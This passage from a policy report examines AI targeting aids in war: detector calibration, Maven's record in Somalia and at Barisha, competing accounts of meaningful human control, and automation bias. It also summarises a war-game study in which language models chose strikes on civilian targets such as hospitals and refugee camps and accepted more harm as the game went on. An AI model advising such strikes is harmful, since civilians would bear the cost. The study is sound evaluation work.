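The confidence score beside a yellow box should help the user notice some of this, but only if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that the scores match how often the labels are right. Suppose the makers of a launcher detector test it on pictures of which half show launchers and half show ordinary lorries, and find that the scores are well calibrated. They then send it to a district where one long vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. In the test, the prior odds were even, so a score of 0.9 meant odds of 9 to 1, and the evidence had a likelihood ratio of nine. In the district, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the same evidence gives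 odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%, but the screen still shows 0.9.

That calculation assumes that launchers and lorries in the district look as they did in the test. If they do not, the score may be worse or better than the corrected 8%, and finding out which requires checking a sample from the district. This means establishing what each vehicle really was, which is difficult behind enemy lines. Retraining creates another problem, because earlier test results may not apply to the updated model. Viveros Álvarez thinks any advertised success rate could be deceptive for systems that keep learning from new data.

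### A war game for language models

Detectors sometimes misidentify objects. Language models can also recommend actions, and a model that correctly identifies a hospital might still recommend bombing it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) introduces a test for this second kind of failure.

He had language models play six unnamed countries in an air war over 14 turns, with a single model controlling all six in each run. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were on military targets such as an airbase, five were on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power station, and five were on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Another copy of the software summarised the results and started the next turn.

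Drinkall tested Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 because all three companies had links to American defence work. Each model completed 30 runs, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. To measure each model's tolerance for harm, he gave every civilian and dual-use target an expected death toll, the average from three real attacks on that type of target. A railway station counted as 30 deaths and a hospital as 210.

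| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian-target strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

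Even Llama chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of the 252 actions (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns). But a single attack on a refugee camp is a serious failure, however many sensible actions surround it. All three models also accepted more harm as the war went on, which a single-question test would not have shown. Drinkall's statistics support a difference between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes, but do not clearly separate GPT-4o from either. The choice of region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes.

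Drinkall acknowledges the study's limits. Half of the options available to the models were strikes, which may have encouraged them to fight. He did not simulate uncertainty about what the targets were, and he had no human players to compare with the models. The models also played governments, whereas a model inside MSS would advise an officer who could reject its advice. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested, so the rates describe outdated models, though anyone could run the same test on a current one.

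Mavi and colleagues gave models openly unlawful orders and counted the refusals. Drinkall considers that useful but insufficient. His dual-use results suggest that a model that refuses every openly unlawful order could still give poor advice on many ordinary targets, because attacking a power station, for example, can be lawful or unlawful depending on what it supplies and who would suffer.

### Somalia before and after Maven

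None of these tests measures civilian harm. The most direct attempt to measure it is a joint investigation that the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. The investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after.

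In the first period, Airwars documented 64 strikes, which killed at least 25 civilians and injured eight. In the second, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths. About one strike in seven reportedly killed or injured civilians before Maven, and more than one in five did afterwards, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article.

Total deaths therefore roughly tripled. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike to 0.52. The change from one in seven to one in five, or from roughly 9 strikes out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, a gap of that size would appear about a quarter of the time even if the risk per strike had not changed.

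The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then led US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for who could be a target had "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi names all these factors himself.

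The timing of the increase suggests that the change in rules caused it. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, gives 19 strikes for 2016. If that count uses the same definitions, about 45 of the 64 strikes before Maven fell outside 2016, probably nearly all of them in 2017. In that case, the yearly number had already more than doubled before the software arrived, and it rose to an average of about 77 afterwards. After Trump lifted restrictions again in his second term, US forces carried out a record 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025, more than under Bush, Obama and Biden combined (DeCamp, 2026, *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*). Maven had arrived eight years earlier, so it can hardly explain that jump.

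Maven also seems to have had little influence at the start of the second period. The special operators found it useless and disconnected it, and Manson wrote that it "may as well have been in a closet". The Maven team then sent someone to work alongside the analysts and persuade them to try again. Detection gradually became useful, but Manson told Hendrix that it stayed "extremely shonky" for years. December 2017 is therefore a poor date for separating strikes with AI from strikes without it. A fairer test would start when operators began to rely on the detections, but that date is not public.

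The casualty data also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* acknowledges that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the methods may not match exactly across the whole period. Official denials can also be wrong. In April 2018 US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, but a year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). Amnesty International interviewed 150 people about strikes in Somalia and found none who had ever spoken to an American or Somali official about them (The Intercept, 2019).

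So the Somalia figures do not show that Maven led to more civilian deaths, or support the claim Shabibi set out to test, that it made strikes more precise. If Maven had sharply reduced harm per strike, the figures might show some sign of it even under looser rules, although the other changes could have hidden a modest benefit. Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI, because the Pentagon rarely reveals which strikes involved it.

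### The vehicle at Barisha

A case from October 2019 shows more clearly how a detection can lead to an attack. American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was riding home with two friends after working at an olive press.

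Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Shabibi connects the book's account with what Barakat had told the American broadcaster NPR.

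On this account the software was accurate, because it detected a vehicle that was really there. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the mistake was to treat a vehicle near the raid as a threat, and Maven did not help with that judgement. If the software had missed the vehicle, the helicopters might never have attacked it. The same detection would have been useful if the vehicle had been carrying gunmen towards the American soldiers, which is presumably what the commander feared.

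### The case that better information spares civilians

Supporters of military AI point to the mistakes people can make without it. Before Maven, five people might watch one drone feed all day and still miss a lot. Tired analysts overlook children and misread vehicles. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten Afghan civilians. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Another member, who had seen a friendly-fire attack by American forces in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would have recognised patterns that the people missed.

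Merging records can help as much as recognising objects. When American forces in Afghanistan began to use Palantir's data software in 2011, the software showed that they had raided one location at least 20 times, which is useful to know before deciding whether to raid it again. Manson also heard people argue that tagging every piece of data lets investigators trace how a mistake happened, which was much harder with paper records and separate screens. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians.

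Supporters could also argue that a detector trained to find civilians would make much less dangerous errors. If it wrongly flags a group of soldiers as a family, the attacker may lose an opportunity or take a second look. Commanders could therefore set its threshold low and accept many false alarms, which would be reckless with a detector used to nominate targets.

A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people promise it will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks that is easy to answer, since software can spot civilians and warning signs that people miss, but he thinks the overall effect is unclear. In the Kabul example, a detector could help if somebody failed to notice a child in the picture, but it would help much less if everyone saw the car and misjudged what the driver was doing, as may have happened at Barisha.

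A system that reduces civilian deaths per strike could still increase total civilian deaths if it leads to more strikes. If better information cut civilian deaths per strike by a quarter and commanders carried out twice as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half. Some of those extra strikes might shorten a war or protect other civilians, so the death toll from strikes is not the only moral consideration. Supporters of Maven tend to offer evidence about speed when asked for evidence that it has reduced civilian deaths, either per strike or in total.

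### What evidence would settle it

The detectors need fairly ordinary tests. The Pentagon would need to publish recall and false-alarm rates for each type of object and terrain, at the thresholds units actually use, and repeat the tests when a model changes. It could withhold details that would help an enemy hide.

The effect on civilians is harder to measure. Investigators would need records showing, for each strike, whether software had nominated the target, which other sources supported it, how long people spent checking, and what rules were in force. They would also need the recommendations that people rejected, because strike records don't include harmful strikes that were prevented. Someone independent would have to find out who died. The best comparison would then be between similar targets under the same rules, some found by software and some not, or between units that received the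 software at different times.

Researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, using the usual statistical standards. Shabibi had 217 strikes in total. The Iran war, with more than 12,000 targets struck by early April 2026, was large enough for this comparison, provided that the military recorded which targets software had nominated.

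The recommendations may not have reduced civilian harm. In February 2024 American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven had helped to identify them, Airwars reported. The US military later accepted that one of the strikes had "more likely than not" killed two civilians, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) identifies one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said of AI's role that it "did not know".

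Official casualty counts exist for some campaigns. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes a report to Congress, made public in August 2026, in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians. Such a count is evidence about AI only if it can be matched with a record of how each target was chosen. In Somalia, counts have become harder to obtain. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December.

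## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often targeting software is wrong, so much depends on the people who approve its recommendations. Governments usually respond to this worry by promising to keep weapons under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a challenge to one of those promises.

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that weapons systems would "always be under human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, compared this with a doctrine note that his ministry had issued in 2011. The note described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a person, who authorises the attack. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire without this authorisation would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal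 if the system assessed the rules of war properly.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) pointed out that a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so "human control" on its own rules out almost nothing. It called for *meaningful* control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the likely effects, and why any object "has been suggested as a target". A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

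"Meaningful human control" was a major theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, but people often dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper from the UN's disarmament institute (UNIDIR), warned that the shorter phrase could also mean control over a weapon, or over critical functions such as selecting targets. Someone can have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a commander who can switch off a targeting program controls the program, but may have little control over the strike it recommends on a particular warehouse.

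Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, gave UN delegates a fuller account in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They began with two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really in control. Later polling is consistent with the first premise. In a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, *Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026).

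From these premises Roff and Moyes derived four elements of control:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
3. A person acts in time, and someone or something can still intervene.
4. People are accountable to a certain standard.

They wanted armed forces to build in control before a war, through design and training, and to reinforce it afterwards by holding people to account. But they also insisted on control over each attack during the fighting. A general's order for a whole campaign would not be enough, because the general cannot know the circumstances of each attack. They worried that armed forces might get round this by stretching the word "attack" to cover, for example, a week of strikes across a province, so that all of them would need only a single approval.

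### Informed approval of each attack

The most intuitive account of control is that a person approves each attack and understands what they are approving. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate this with a counterexample in which a person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot without knowing the target or the reason for the attack.

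Horowitz and Scharre list several requirements for meaningful human control. The operator should make an informed, conscious decision, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Engineers should have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and operators should be properly trained.

The best argument for this account is that the legal questions concern particular attacks. When governments approved "rocket stores" as a class of target, nobody could have known whether the rockets would still be in the warehouse on the afternoon of an attack, or whether the market next door would be open. Informed approval also leaves an identifiable person who can answer for the decision.

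It is harder to say how much information is enough. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that favours strict limits, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot in control, because he understands his weapon and judges the situation.

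They therefore prefer Article 36's word "adequate", and they let people rely on one another's work, but not blindly. The commander in the warehouse case does not need to watch the drone video if a competent analyst has watched it. It is less clear that he can rely on a program in the same way, because he can ask the analyst what she could not see, and she is answerable for what she tells him.

### Tracking and tracing

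Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, draw on the philosophy of free will. Philosophers have long asked when people control their own actions, and John Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that a person must act through a decision process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man whose phobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first requirement, because he sees the reason to go but cannot act on it. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat people, software and screens together as one decision process, and they turn the two requirements into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

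**Tracking** means that the process responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so a relevant change in the facts would change the result. Suppose the software gives an 80% probability that the warehouse stores rockets and recommends a strike. Tracking requires that the process would not have led to a strike if the building had contained flour.

It might fail this test. If every rocket store in the program's training data had heavy lorries visiting at night, the program may have learned only to recognise night-time lorries, and it would also recommend bombing a bakery's depot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. Even if the warehouse does contain rockets, a program that only recognises lorries is right by luck.

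The process must also respond to people's reasons. The commander wants to destroy the rockets without killing shoppers. If the market opens a day early, the plan should change, but a program that ranks options only by speed will not change it. A planner who checks the market's opening days can make up for this, because the condition applies to the people and the software together.

A reviewer can fail to track the facts too. If she approves 99 of every 100 correct nominations and 98 of every 100 wrong ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 99/98, or about 1.01, so the commander learns almost nothing from it about whether the target is correct.

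**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They do not have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Similarly, if an exhausted officer approves a bad strike at the end of a 20-hour shift, responsibility might trace back to whoever scheduled the shift.

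In the warehouse case, suppose an engineer knows that the software counts copied reports twice, so the 80% should be 40%. She assumes strikes are the army's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but believes testers have confirmed the 80%. Nobody both understands the system and feels answerable for the strike, so the recommendation fails the tracing condition even though everyone involved is competent and honest. It could pass if the engineer explained the double counting to the commander.

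Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. They do not claim that control makes a system good. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and gets the unlawful attack he wanted, both conditions for control are satisfied, and he is guilty because he was in control.

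### Control spread across many people

Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that any analysis of human control should begin with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. In practice they divide the work, so control is spread across the targeting process, and Ekelhof thinks it is a mistake to look for a single person who holds it.

Horowitz and Scharre point out that in a planned air strike, the pilot may have had no part in selecting the target, and relies on sensors and computers to find it and guide the bomb. If investigators looked only at the pilot, they would conclude that nobody had much control over the choice of target. The commander has authority over that choice but personally sees very little of the evidence.

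In a related argument, Roorda (2015) held in *NATO's Targeting Process* that autonomous weapons could be lawful in many situations if people followed steps like NATO's and made the critical decisions about when and how to use them. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, describes a hypothetical autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. It argues that a public debate about the operator alone would overlook the designers, and the planner who allowed such weapons into the area.

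The distributed view is most useful for decision-support systems, because it directs attention to the people with the most influence. The officer who set the 75% threshold for nominations affects every strike that follows, whereas an approver affects one at a time. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven criticise Roorda for assuming that existing procedures will be enough. A rule that commanders must understand a new system does not make them understand it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

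Roff and Moyes also disagree with the distributed view if it means that careful planning at headquarters can replace judgement about each attack. But the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff described human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

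The United States has avoided the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The case for this wording is that people can exercise judgement without being able to steer or stop a weapon. At least 30 countries have automatic defences against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft, according to Horowitz and Scharre. These may have to fire faster than a person could respond, so people supervise them and decide when to switch them on and off, but do not approve each shot. The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgement required to differ between, for example, defending a ship in open sea and bombing a building in a town.

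It also lets the armed forces decide what is appropriate. Supporters of the rival phrase have complained that "judgment" is more passive, since a person can judge a situation well and still be unable to affect it. But Ekelhof compared several of these formulas in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) and concluded that they had many parallels, with disputes "mostly confined to the margins".

For decision-support systems, the American term, "judgement", may demand more than "control". Someone reviewing a recommendation already has control in the narrow sense, because nothing happens until they approve it. But they may not have formed their own judgement about whether to approve it.

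### Objections to the concept

Horowitz and Scharre warn that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that seems to answer questions but only renames them. Ekelhof writes more bluntly in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" was only ever a sign that governments still had to work out what kind of control they needed. Article 36 (2016) likewise said that it had always presented the phrase as a way of structuring the debate. Supporters can add that the law of war already contains vague standards. No formula determines when civilian harm becomes "excessive", but lawyers can still recognise clear violations, just as anyone can see that the person watching the light bulb is not in control. This seems a good enough defence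 of the phrase as a starting point for diplomats, but a colonel who has to decide how many nominations one officer may review in a shift needs a more specific standard.

Another objection is that control by many people hides responsibility. When forty people have contributed to a strike, each can blame somebody else. Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who remain the official decision-makers in a process they barely influence. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

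Horowitz and Scharre would hold each person responsible for their own part of the work, such as choosing the target or releasing the weapon. This works when every mistake falls within somebody's job. In the warehouse case, it may have been nobody's job to check whether one report was a copy of another. The tracing condition would expose that gap, because it requires a particular person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility. To answer the objection, a force that distributes control therefore needs an explicit list of who checks what, not just a count of the people who reviewed the strike.

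The most serious objection is that militaries should not prefer worse human judgement to better machine judgement. Suppose a program can tell a rocket launcher from a crane 95 times in 100, whichever it is shown, and an officer can do so 85 times. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the program will be right in about 77% of those. An officer who always overrules the program when they disagree will therefore usually make the decision worse.

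But a decision-support system can use both the program and the officer. Suppose the force attacks only when both say "launcher". If their errors are independent, they will both mistake a crane for a launcher 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, of the time, compared with 5% for the program alone. So the officer, though the weaker judge, still greatly reduces the danger to civilians. However, the two will agree on only about 81% of real launchers, and some of those they miss may go on to kill people. Commanders might accept that risk in a town but not in open desert.

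Human and machine errors may be partly independent. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) note that tests with deliberately misleading inputs have shown that AI systems can make perceptual mistakes that people would easily avoid. They conclude that people have an important role as a fail-safe, even when the machine performs well on average.

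Article 36 gives a more principled reply in a 2013 paper. It argues that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, so the law of war has no correct solution for a better machine to find. It adds that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose not to. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, doubts in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that the machine would be neutral, because developers build assumptions into it. A program that looks for threatening movement might flag a disabled civilian whose way of walking was missing from its training data.

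These replies are stronger for some questions than for others. It would be hard to defend ignoring a well-tested program on whether an object is a crane. But an accuracy test cannot measure whether destroying the rockets is worth the likely deaths in the flats across the road.

### Why the standard fits decision support awkwardly

Debates about autonomous weapons are mostly about whether a person decides at all. With a DSS, a person always decides, at least formally, so clicking "approve" would satisfy Article 36's demand for a positive action. Some of the usual safeguards also lose their purpose. The ICRC has proposed limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates and on what scale, so that it stays within a situation its commander could foresee. A program that ranks buildings doesn't attack them, however long it runs, so it might be more relevant to limit the kinds of target it may nominate,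 or how many it may nominate in a day.

The larger difficulty is that control "over individual attacks" begins when there is an attack to consider, and by then the software has already narrowed the choice. Bode argues that thinking about a human in the loop draws attention to this last stage and away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. She prefers the term human *agency*, the ability to make choices and act, which she thinks people and machines come to share when they work together.

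Still, the group that coined the phrase foresaw part of the problem. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control must be more than "pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Someone who does this when a computer indicates a target is using something much closer to a decision-support system than to an autonomous weapon. Article 36's original demand for information on why an object "has been suggested" also applies more naturally to software that makes suggestions.

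Building on this, Amoroso and colleagues describe the main danger of decision support as "epistemic distortion", meaning that the machine's conclusions change what people believe about the situation. They adapt the ICRC's approach to autonomous weapons into a parallel requirement for decision-support systems. Decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system has perceived the situation correctly, form well-informed judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice.

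### Four working conditions

This report combines these accounts into four conditions for judging whether a person who approves a recommendation controls the decision. None of the writers discussed here proposes exactly this list.

1. **The person understands the basis of the advice.** The approver of the warehouse strike should know that the nomination rests on night-time traffic and two reports, and roughly how reliable such nominations have been. This comes from Article 36's information requirement, Roff and Moyes's transparency and the tracing condition. It does not require knowledge of how a neural network works.
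2. **The person has independent information.** If approvers know nothing beyond the recommendation, their decisions can only follow it, and their agreement is not evidence that it is right. The approver, or someone whose work the approver can question, needs another source, such as a fresh drone flight or an analyst who has not seen the program's answer. Tracking and the arithmetic of the launcher and the crane both point to this condition.
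3. **The person has time to weigh it.** The Committee for Robot Arms Control demanded sufficient time for deliberation, and the first two conditions are of little use without it. Faster software does not necessarily provide the time. Amoroso and colleagues discuss nuclear early warning, where a missile may arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but checking that it was not a false alarm could use up all the minutes gained.
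4. **The person can refuse without penalty.** Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. Refusal should therefore carry no more risk to a career than approval does. Officers would still answer for carelessness in either direction.

Amoroso and colleagues would probably accept all four conditions. Roff and Moyes would add accountability after the event, which the list omits because it covers only what a person needs when deciding. Horowitz and Scharre would add testing and training, and they might reject the requirement for independent information as too strict, since the fighter pilot in their example has only his sensors. Defenders of the American wording could say that how much of each condition is appropriate depends on the situation.

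Other accounts conflict with the list more deeply. Ekelhof's view implies that it is wrong to look for all four conditions in one approver, because different people in the targeting process may satisfy them collectively. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow the responsible person to be a designer who never sees the warehouse. Bode would extend the conditions to the system's whole life cycle, starting with the choice of training data, because an approver could satisfy all four and still see only the buildings the software selected.

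A more sceptical writer on the ICRC's blog (2018) doubts that people can meaningfully control autonomous weapons at all, arguing that the limits of human attention, the amount of data and the speed of the machines steadily reduce the room for moral choice. All three problems affect decision support too. Amoroso and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing time pressure inherent in a situation, such as an incoming missile, from pressure that commanders create by expecting people to keep up with the software. If the staff have three days to plan the strike on the warehouse and the approver gets four minutes to review it, the commander has created the time pressure.

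## How does automation bias affect the people who review recommendations?

A reviewer who understands a recommendation, has another source of information, has time to think and is free to refuse may still approve a bad target because the software proposed it. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly in students, pilots and doctors, and divide it into two kinds of error.

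An error of *commission* means following wrong advice. The analyst in the warehouse case would make one if the software labelled a crane as a launcher and she passed the label on, even though the picture plainly showed a crane. An error of *omission* means missing something because the machine did not flag it. She would make one if she overlooked a playground behind the warehouse because the software gave no warning. Omissions are probably harder for reviewers to guard against, because a wrong label at least gives them something to question.

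### Students in a simulated cockpit

In the best-known experiment on both errors, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, and also watched a map and some gauges for 100 events that called for a button press. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

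Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a comparison of students who worked with and without an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations. Only one of them followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

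On average, these students guessed that the aid was right a little over 80% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So people can underestimate a machine's overall accuracy and still follow it when it is wrong.

The aid nevertheless improved their results. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, against 83.7 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held, the advantage would disappear once the aid failed on about a fifth of events. That estimate is rough, because people might rely less on a worse aid. Skitka also counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even the wrong response. The estimate also gives every mistake equal weight, although some mistakes in air strikes are worse than others.

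Professional pilots have behaved much like students pressing buttons for course credit, who have little reason to be careful. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alert system displayed a false engine fire warning. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

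### Why people go along with the machine

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. An analyst who can accept a yellow box with one click, but has to fill in a form to reject it, has the same incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected. Requiring her to open the video would not fully solve the problem, because people can discount contradictory evidence or look at it without taking it in.

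Anchoring, by contrast, affects people who do think about the answer. An anchor is a first figure that pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose the analyst would have put the chance that the warehouse is military at 50% without the software. She sees its estimate of 80%, finds it too high, and settles on 70%. She believes she has corrected the software's estimate, but seeing it has raised her own by 20 points. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, examines both anchoring and automation bias. It measures automation bias by how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. An armed force could measure that only if its analysts recorded their own view before seeing the software's output, and they can't do that if the video already has the software's box drawn on it.

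People also put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka told Aviation Today that this "social loafing" extends to computers, which people treat as members of the team and sometimes as an authority that knows better. In her experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Targeting also involves many people, so a lawyer may assume the analyst has checked the software's label, while the analyst assumes the lawyer would have stopped anything doubtful.

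Finally, people come to trust a system when its recommendations are right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

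Some of this trust is sensible. A reviewer who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has good reason to spend less time on the next one. Her trust becomes bias when she relaxes more than the record justifies, or when the record comes from conditions different from the current ones.

### How much do training and experience help?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the standard synthesis of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They linked it to complacency, which means monitoring a usually reliable machine too little. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. They argued that both problems depend heavily on where people direct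 their attention, which would explain why knowing that a machine can fail is not enough to prevent them.

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did better than novices, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%.

Training can reduce automation bias even if it cannot prevent it. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Those taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 wrong recommendations out of six, compared with 3.8 for students given ordinary instructions. Ordering students to verify every recommendation made no clear difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures reduced errors of omission.

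Adding a second person did not help either. Pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, even though the co-pilots had orders to watch for the same events. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, so they could not spend all their time checking, but few officers in a headquarters can. This is a problem for any force that treats the number of people who looked at a target as evidence of careful review.

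### Nine thousand people and some aircraft

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and aviation. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested a military task on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They studied the problem partly because misplaced reliance on automatic settings had contributed to fatal accidents with the Patriot missile system in 2003.

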